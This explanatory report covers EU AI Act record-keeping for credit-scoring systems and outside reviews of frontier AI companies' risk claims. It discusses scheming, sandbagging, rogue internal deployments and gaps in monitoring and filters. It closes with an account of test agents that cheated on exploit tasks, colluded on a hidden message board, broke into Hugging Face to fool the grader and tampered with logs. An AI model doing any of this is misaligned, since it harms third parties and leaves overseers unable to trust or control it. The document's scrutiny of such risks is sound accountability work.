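Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log must help people identify risks and major changes, monitor the system after sale and supervise its daily operation. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the Act lists minimum contents, including when each use started and ended and who verified any match. For other uses, the developer decides which events to record, so a credit-scoring log could contain every input behind a score, or little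 more than the score and the time.

Articles 19 and 26 require the developer and the operator to keep the logs they control. If the software runs on the developer's servers, the developer probably holds most of the log, and an evaluator who asks only the bank may get very little of it.

Article 26 also requires operators to follow the instructions, monitor the system and tell the developer about relevant findings. If they have reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, they must warn the authority and stop using it.

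Public bodies and lenders that use credit scoring must also assess the system's effects on people's rights before they first use it. The assessment describes who will be affected, what harm they might suffer and how staff will oversee the system. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* introduces a draft questionnaire for this assessment. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that operators will have to use the final version and send the results to the authority. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes a related Commission method for EU-funded researchers that rates the likelihood and severity of harm on a four-level scale without numerical scores.

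After the sale, Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires it to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they occurred. The deadline depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious incidents, which include serious harm to health, property or the environment and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights

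These are maximum periods, and they start when the developer, or in some cases the operator, learns of the incident. The developer can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect later study of the causes.

| Record | Who makes it | Who keeps it, and for how long | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
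| Technical documentation | Developer | Developer, until 10 years after the system goes on the market | Authorities, on request |
| Instructions | Developer | Developer, for the same period | Operators, and usually the public |
| Logs | The system | Whoever controls them, for a period suited to the system's purpose and at least six months | Authorities, on request |
| Rights assessment | Some operators | Operator; no fixed period | The authority receives the results |
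| Monitoring plan and data | Developer | Developer; 10 years for the plan, no fixed period for the data | Authorities, on request |
| Incident report | Developer | No fixed period | The authority receives it |

Other laws can change how long logs must be kept, and data protection law may require earlier deletion. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep their logs with the records that financial law requires, so they may hold them much longer than six months.

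### What authorities can demand

Each country appoints market surveillance authorities to enforce the rules. For banks, this is normally the financial supervisor. Article 74 gives the authority full access to the documentation and the data the developer used for training and testing, where it needs them for its work. It can obtain source code only if the code is necessary to assess compliance and checks based on the data and documents have proved insufficient. The Dutch identity office couldn't explain its passport photo checker because the supplier had the information, but an authority with these powers can request such information directly from the developer.

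Under Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality commission, now ask the market surveillance authority for documents, and the authority must obtain them from the company if necessary. These bodies can still ask companies directly where other laws give them that power. If they can't tell from the documents whether the system broke the law, they can ask the authority to organise a technical test.

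Academics and journalists get no access under either article. A rejected borrower can ask the lender to explain the system's role in the decision, but can't demand the log or the test reports. A large company that gives an authority misleading information in reply to a request risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### The duties in force in December 2026

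The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. It postponed Articles 6 to 27 of the AI Act, which cover documentation, logs, instructions, retention, operators' duties and rights assessments. These articles will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses subject to the earlier date.

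The articles on monitoring, incidents and authorities' access are in a different chapter, which the omnibus did not postpone. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 still applies to provisions without their own date. This has led to conflicting advice about when incident reporting starts. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, while Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems.

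The central bank's date is more convincing because Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, doesn't apply yet. The Act also exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The maker of a credit-scoring system therefore probably has no duty under Article 73 in December 2026.

Other parts of the Act do apply. It bans some practices outright, and since August banks have had to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). Market surveillance authorities received their powers the same month, but according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026), enforcement can begin only once each country has set up its authorities.

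The exemption for existing systems could last for years because it depends on when the first unit of a type and model went on the market. If a developer first sells a scoring model in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged, a bank that buys it in 2029 gets it without any of these records. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Lenders often retrain their models, which might count as a significant change, but the Act doesn't say how much retraining would qualify.

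### Unfinished standards and guidance

Technical standards are supposed to turn the Act's general duties into specific instructions. A company that follows an officially published "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

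CEN-CENELEC is working on two standards for logging. *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the European adoption of an international standard, sets common requirements for logging and a shared way of describing events. Its catalogue entry gave June 2027 as the publication date. The *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is a separate European draft that went out for comment in May 2026. In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that the international text had reached its final draft but that neither standard was finished. Until the standards are finished, developers have no agreed European format for the logs.

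The guidance on reporting incidents is also late. The Act required it by August 2025, but according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025), the Commission published only a draft and a report template, on 26 September 2025. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system that lets authorities identify harmful patterns. The Commission took comments on the draft until November 2025. Interoperable Europe, an EU website for public administrations, listed incident reporting among the subjects of guidance planned for 2026, but no final version appears to have come out by early December.

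The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. Under the omnibus, the Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for credit scoring. The European Parliament and Council argue that this lets developers fit the monitoring to their own organisation. It may also make different developers' monitoring results harder to compare.

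### A credit-scoring system

In this invented example, a software company first sells a scoring model to a bank in January 2028. The model estimates the chance that someone who applies for a personal loan of up to €20,000 will default within three years. In the first year the bank scores 10,000 applicants and lends to 6,000 of them. The Act would yield:

- technical documentation with the purpose, the training data and the accuracy in tests
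- instructions that tell the bank which loans and applicants the model suits
- a log of 10,000 scores, with the details that the developer chose to record
- the bank's assessment of the effects on applicants' rights
- a monitoring plan, and any performance data that the developer collects
- reports of any serious incidents

If the log includes the type and size of each loan, an evaluator can count how often the bank scored someone outside the stated purpose, for example for a €30,000 loan. The evaluator could check that the log is complete by comparing it with the bank's own list of applications. If the log has only scores and times, the evaluator can't make this count. The count also depends on how the developer worded the purpose. If the documents describe it only as "to assess creditworthiness", scoring someone for the €30,000 loan is within bounds.

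Even a detailed log ends when the model produces a score, so it doesn't record how the bank uses that score. If the bank also used the scores to choose tenants for flats it owns, the evidence would be in the letting department's files, which the Act doesn't require the bank to link to the log. A rejected applicant or a member of staff might be the first to reveal this use.

To check whether the scores were right, an evaluator has to compare them with repayments. If the model gave 1,000 borrowers a 5% risk of defaulting within three years, about 50 of them should default in that time. If 80 do, the default rate is 8%, with a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the model's estimate of 5% is well outside the range. A recession could be the cause, so the evaluator would also want to know whether defaults rose as much at other lenders.

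The evaluator needs each borrower's score and outcome to calculate an AUC like those in the sepsis studies. The total number of defaults isn't enough, because a model that gave every applicant the average risk would predict that total correctly but couldn't help the bank choose between applicants.

The six-month minimum for logs is a problem here because the Act would not clearly stop the bank from deleting a January 2028 score that July, although the three-year outcome isn't known until January 2031. If default means missing three monthly payments in a row, very few loans can default in the first six months. A bank that deleted its scores would later know who had defaulted but not what the model had predicted for them. It could run the model again if it still had the applicants' original data and the exact version of the software. The Act requires the developer to keep the documentation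 for ten years, but not a working copy of each version.

A supervisor could argue that six months is too short in this case. The Act requires a period suited to the system's purpose, and a three-year prediction can't be checked in less than three years. Financial law may also require the bank to keep the scores. Early deletion is a greater risk with a lender or software company outside those rules, especially if it treats six months as the standard period.

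Another gap is that the developer must monitor accuracy, but the bank knows who repaid. Article 72 requires the developer to collect relevant data, which operators may provide. It doesn't clearly oblige the bank to share every repayment record, and a bank that follows the governance rules in financial law counts as having met its own monitoring duty. Unless the contract requires the bank to share outcomes, the developer might notice that average scores have changed but be unable to tell whether the scores are right.

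Neither company knows how the 4,000 rejected applicants would have repaid. Some will have borrowed elsewhere, and credit bureaus, which collect repayment records from many lenders, can show how they repaid those loans. But these borrowers aren't typical of all 4,000, since another lender saw a reason to accept them.

The bank could learn more by lending to a random sample of applicants just below its cut-off. Suppose the model predicted a 15% risk of default for 200 such applicants, but only 12 defaulted. The actual rate would be 6%, give or take 3.3 points, so the model overestimated the risk for people near the cut-off. The bank would learn little about applicants with much worse scores, because it couldn't responsibly lend to them.

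Incident reports probably wouldn't reveal these errors. A wrong score that leads the bank to refuse someone a loan isn't automatically a serious incident. Illegal discrimination could be one, but somebody has to compare the results for different groups to find it. The omnibus lets developers and operators use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias when other data isn't sufficient, but it doesn't require the bank to do so. It also forbids giving other parties access to data used on this basis and requires its deletion, at the latest, once the bias is corrected. An outside auditor might therefore get only the bank's totals for each group.

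### Cost and access

Companies object mainly to the cost. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the omnibus mostly made cosmetic changes and provided more time. Banks welcomed the delay, according to Clancy. The European Parliament and Council accept part of the complaint, acknowledging that delays in standards and in national authorities' preparations made compliance more burdensome than expected. The omnibus also lets small and mid-sized companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation.

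The opposite criticism is that authorities see most of the records only if they ask. They automatically receive incident reports, operators' warnings and the results of rights assessments, and they can read the public database, but none of these has to include the log, the full test reports or the repayment data. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, makes a similar point about general-purpose models, where the most demanding duties depend on what developers themselves declare.

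Both criticisms can be correct, because a company has to pay for the documents even if no authority ever reads them. The timing makes the second more serious. If a borrower complains in September 2028 about a decision made that January, the log may already be gone when the authority asks for it. The omnibus lets the EU's AI Office order companies to preserve data, but an order can't recover a deleted log, and the power covers only systems the Office supervises, such as those built on a company's own general-purpose model. Scoring systems that banks provide are generally not among them.

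The bank could keep one line per applicant, with the date, model version, score, decision and eventual repayment. This would be more useful than sending every document to the authorities, which would not help much unless they had staff to read it all. At one kilobyte per line, records for a million applicants would take up about a gigabyte, so storage would cost almost nothing. Privacy is a more serious objection to keeping the data for years, but the bank could replace names with codes and store the key separately. Each year, it could send its supervisor a short table showing the number of loans and defaults at each level of predicted risk, and the supervisor could check a sample against the bank's accounts.

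## Outside reviews of AI companies' risk assessments

When a company claims that its AI model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, an evaluator has to judge the company's evidence and reasoning. The claim concerns events that have not happened, so the evaluator can't check it against outcomes the way a bank can eventually compare its credit scores with repayments.

Between October 2025 and November 2026, outsiders reviewed several such claims about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. One team worked mostly from published documents, while another spent eleven weeks with a company's internal data and staff. The companies that develop these models also operate them, using them to write code and do research. Much of the risk they assess comes from this internal use, which customers can't observe.

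### Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by "scheming", or secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside review of that argument. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had the chance to comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise relied on public material.

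DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled people and aware of its own situation. It tested Gemini on proxy tasks for these abilities and concluded that the model lacked at least one. The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly and releasing the tests, but they needed more information to assess the conclusion properly.

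The reviewers couldn't tell exactly which system DeepMind's claim covered, because "AI model" could mean the trained network alone or the network together with its tools, memory and safeguards. A network that can only answer questions has fewer ways to do damage than the same network with permission to change Google's code, so a test of the network alone may reveal little about the full system.

The reviewers also lacked a description of the setting in which the model would be used. DeepMind wrote that its case covered "internal deployment", which could mean its own laboratory or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. It did not specify which teams would use the model, for which tasks, or who could stop it and how quickly. Yet its argument depends on human oversight. DeepMind assumed that ordinary supervision prevents all but the most skilled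 employees from doing severe harm, and that a model would therefore need exceptional stealth. Nobody can check this assumption without knowing what the supervision involves. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time, which is a reason to doubt it.

DeepMind described its tests in detail, but the reviewers wanted to know why the results would hold outside them. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or the right tools, or because it is deliberately doing badly, known as "sandbagging". DeepMind took no measures against sandbagging. Barrett and colleagues judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini did poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

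DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" either, so the reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They then looked for disasters that had required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. A 2012 software error at the trading firm Knight Capital is a weaker example because its losses, more than $460 million, were below the reviewers' threshold.

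Both events were accidents, so DeepMind could reply that they have no bearing on scheming, and most of its paper limits the claim to scheming. But in the diagram of the safety case, DeepMind claims more broadly that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned, and the CrowdStrike case is relevant to that. A reviewer can't settle the matter until DeepMind chooses between the two claims.

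It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on Gemini's release or had published it as exploratory research. Many of these gaps would be unremarkable in a research paper, but the reviewers applied the stricter standard for a release decision. They attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular.

Because they had little contact with the company, they spent much of their time reconstructing what they had not received, such as an analysis of the ways the model could cause harm. In a closer exchange, they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing documents. They recommend that developers supply, among other things:

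- the decision that the safety case supports, and the exact version of the model and system
- a description of where the system runs, who uses it, what it can reach and who can stop it
- the full design of each test, including the prompts, tools and pass marks, with reasons for the pass marks
- representative logs, output from the monitoring software, and examples of failures and near misses
- evidence that the safeguards were running in the setting that the claim covers
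- the changes that would make the safety case invalid

DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for "immediate successors" within four months, but it gave no measurable sign that would show when the conclusion no longer held. Developers are trying to improve models' planning and awareness of context to make them more useful, and these improvements could undermine a safety case that depends on a model's weaknesses.

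### METR's pilot with four companies

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had much closer access to the systems it assessed. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

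Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out as it works. An evaluator who sees only the final answer may not be able to tell whether a model couldn't do a task or decided not to, and the written reasoning can help. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. DeepMind's reviewers were not given a model to test in its internal setting or an account of the oversight there.

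METR added its own tests and public research. It also used the results of a three-week exercise, listed in METR's *Updates*, in which one of its staff probed part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in February and March 2026 but could not have made those deployments hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

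The companies had less control over the report than in METR's earlier work. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company decided which non-public details METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report without needing anyone's approval. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

But a company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell from the report whether a fifth company joined and dropped out. If six companies had started and the two with the weakest safeguards had left after seeing their private reports, the report could describe the other four accurately and still make the industry look safer than it was. New York employers could do something similar by paying for a hiring audit and then not posting it.

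Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that this was a subjective judgement. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

METR stands by its conclusions but openly acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected the work. That need was one reason it offered the silent exit, and it made METR slower to contest redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which makes the report less useful for judging which of the four had the best safeguards.

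A reader commented on METR's summary that the evaluator needs its relationship with the company more than the company needs the evaluation. Funding alone can't correct this imbalance. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but only the companies can give it access to their unreleased models.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, periodically publishes risk reports in which it assesses the dangers its models pose. *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three dangers: misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

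The section on misalignment resembles a safety case, with eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and another is that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. The strength of the claim about safeguards depends on how much of the company's activity its monitoring covers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the document's security content, Anthropic disclosed that the coverage was partial and that staff reviewed a limited number of cases by hand.

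An evaluator needs the coverage figure to interpret a lack of alarms. Suppose monitoring covers 60% of an organisation's AI use and detects 80% of serious incidents in the part it covers. If incidents are spread evenly, it detects 0.60 × 0.80, or 48%, of them. A year without an alarm would then be much weaker evidence of safety than if monitoring detected 80% of all serious incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company later expanded monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, so the August coverage figure is out of date.

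The most serious disclosure concerned the filters that are supposed to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The fault also switched off the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review, so the problem could not show up in the monitoring records.

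Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it used a Claude model to search everything people had typed during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 chosen at random from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations contained information with both harmless and harmful uses.

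The sample of 30 was so small that, by the rule of three, up to about 10% of the 378 exercise transcripts, or nearly 40, could still have contained misuse. A larger uncertainty is how many harmful conversations the search failed to flag. Reading a random sample of the unflagged material would not settle this, because even if 3,000 exchanges all proved harmless, up to 0.1% of the rest, or about 133,000 out of 133 million, could be harmful. An evaluator could learn more by planting known harmful conversations among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

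Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it now says the February report, which rated the risk as very low without considering the contractors' platforms, should have rated it as low. It also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar problems exist. An outsider who received only the February report would have had no reason to ask about those platforms.

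Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment risk from very low to low. According to The Next Web, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating because recent incidents had made it less certain. Senior staff disagreed about the change. Their disagreement became public because Anthropic gave a copy of its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, had it check the draft for omissions, and published the result.

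The model's review called the section candid and largely faithful, but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models' alignment when it could have given a less specific account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. As the review acknowledged, a Claude model is hardly an independent judge of Claude models, but this one had access to records that no outside reader of the report could see.

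### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since 2025. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its opinion of the February report's section on automated research. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to its sample size, framing and lack of detailed answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", whereas New York's auditors report the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown.

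METR agreed with Anthropic about Claude Opus 4.6 because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do research and development in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of those fields. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone.

Outsiders can gather such evidence only about models they can use, so a company is almost the only source of evidence about its internal models. The August report also covered one of these, Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic had no plans to release it and had not run its full set of pre-release tests on it.

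METR published two reviews of sections of the August report, the first in October and the second in November alongside a broader assessment. An "audit card", which has six headings, is a convenient way to compare them. Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed it in 2025 because readers often can't interpret an evaluation without knowing who did it and under what conditions.

| Heading | October review | November review and assessment |
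|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Three METR contributors | METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people |
| Scope | Misalignment section of the August report | Automated-research section, and the pace of research up to October |
| Methods | Close reading | Analysis of internal data and about 15 interviews |
| Access | The internal version of the report | The private report, scores for unreleased models, and data on computing power and staffing |
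| Integrity of the process | Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR controlled its methods and conclusions |
| Review | Minor changes after Anthropic's feedback | A published table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss |

In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) shared Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, as their best guess, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to the training meant to align the models, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led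 them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic did not use its veto or redact anything.

The November work drew on far more data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither sought nor received permission to test the unreleased models itself, a respect in which the four-company pilot had gone further.

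### How access changed the conclusion

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

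The public statement was accurate for that indicator, since 1.97 is below 2. But it would also have been accurate for a speed-up of 1.2, so readers could not have known how close the estimate was to 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

This changed METR's verdict on whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but not its verdict on catastrophic risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, which a reader of the public report would have had much less reason to suspect. The review still agreed with Anthropic that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

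The October and November reviews covered different sections, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of access. The two versions of the August report are better evidence of that effect because they describe the same models at the same time. METR's use of the private version shows that a reviewer can reach a different view after seeing the uncertainty behind a sentence in the public version.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

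The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analysis choices, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

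An evaluator needs a company's older test results, and the conditions under which the company produced them, as much as the latest ones. Errors in the older results distort any comparison between past and recent progress. In an invented example, a company's score rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier scores were too low and the true rise in that period was 13.5 points a year, the ratio is only 1.4, although recent progress is the same.

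METR also tried to work out what caused the acceleration, and was confident that it wasn't faster growth in computing power. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, with other factors more important in late 2025. On that estimate, if the pace of research had doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. Among staff, one researcher described trying far more ideas because AI had made experiments quicker to set up, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

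In informal polls, staff also estimated that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. As Brinsa points out, an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run. A company that published only the poll would have given a very misleading picture of its progress, even if every employee had answered honestly.

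In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the central finding significant despite the uncertainty, and notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Lorica adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far it applies to more complex work.

### What redaction statements tell a reader

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its November conclusions. METR disclosed this in the redaction statement it publishes with each review. These statements explain what power the company had over the text and whether METR's findings depended on anything the company removed.

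METR's statements about withheld information have become more useful over time. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR could compare Anthropic's redacted and unredacted drafts. It judged that the company's public reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. For the four-company pilot, METR stated that, except where noted, it knew of no redacted information important to its conclusions. In November it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend that developers disclose that restricted evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

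Readers can also easily misread a statement that the company removed nothing. The October review has such a statement, but its reviewers had seen only what Anthropic chose to put in its internal report. The November reviewers had seen much more, although their published text has large gaps. A reader who judged the two only by the number of redactions would wrongly trust the October review more. An audit card reduces this risk because it reports the reviewers' access separately from the company's power to edit.

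Even a detailed statement leaves readers dependent on the evaluator's judgement. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have estimated AI's share of the acceleration at 50% rather than 80%, and outsiders can't check which figure better fits the redacted evidence. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

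### Why companies redact

Companies have given three main reasons for withholding evidence. Anthropic (2025) redacted text that could directly increase the risk of misuse, and text whose commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of publishing it. It showed all the redacted text to METR and an internal team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. In November 2026 it said it was also removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

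The risk of misuse is the easiest reason to accept for withholding details, because a full description of a gap in the weapons filters could help someone exploit a similar one elsewhere. The argument that disclosure would speed up rivals is harder for an outsider to assess, because secrecy serves both safety and the company's commercial interest. Publishing a training method that makes research faster might well start a more dangerous race, but a company would want to hide such a method from competitors whatever its views on safety. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

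In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that most companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify, so evaluators should produce and publish concrete evidence rather than only confirm or reject what a company says. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Cotra helped to write a METR report on a recent security incident but was giving a personal view.

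Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn enough about one another's safety practices to copy them. Scientists outside the industry, who don't profit from faster development, could help set standards. And everyone could see which evaluators are competent, making it harder for a company to choose a friendly one.

The first of these benefits conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting, since both concern what competitors would learn. The conflict is limited, though, because rivals could use a description of how a company checks its agents to make their own agents safer, as long as the description leaves out details that would help someone evade the checks. A description of how the company trains a better model would mostly help rivals develop models faster. Figures such as the scores of unreleased models are harder to decide on, because readers need them to judge the pace of research,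 but competitors could also use them to see where the company stands. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property.

### Anthropic's terms for evaluators

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced new terms for outside reviews. It promised a team from METR "employee-like access" and said that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic wants to narrow the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of evaluators.

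Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), it can't veto their conclusions. The October review appeared five days after the announcement but followed the old terms, because Anthropic had engaged the reviewers earlier.

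The loss of the veto matters even if Anthropic would never have used it. When a company can block publication, readers can't tell whether a review is missing because nobody did one or because the company disliked the result. Without a veto, METR can at least publish a verdict and report that the company removed the evidence for it. Anthropic still has a good deal of influence, since a verdict without evidence is easier to dismiss.

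Anthropic also sets conditions for the evaluators. They need expertise in testing frontier models, including how tests can mislead, and they should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including the AI platform Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

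An estimate is hard to repeat when only one organisation has seen the data. Anthropic could let a second evaluator estimate AI's share of the acceleration from the same internal records, without first seeing METR's answer. Close estimates, such as 80% and 75%, would give readers better grounds to trust them even if the records stayed secret, while a wide gap, such as 80% and 30%, would show that the figure depended heavily on the evaluator's judgement.

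## Incident records: the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's transcript searches

METR's reviews of Anthropic concerned potential harm, but in the summer of 2026 its staff also investigated an actual breach. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The investigators had to reconstruct what happened from records, some of which the agents had tampered with.

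### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents with some of their usual safeguards off. Each agent had to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. An estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, and many agents assigned to those programs looked for ways to cheat.

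Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found one another through an improvised message board inside OpenAI's network. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI reports that the agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

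The agents had clearly left their bounds, but it was harder to establish which of them did what, why, and whether they had tried to hide it.

### Seven questions and six days

OpenAI agreed to an investigation by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The agreement limited them to seven questions:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI used them internally or only for testing
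- what prompts and instructions the agents received
- what the agents did, and in what order
- how they reasoned, and how their reasoning changed
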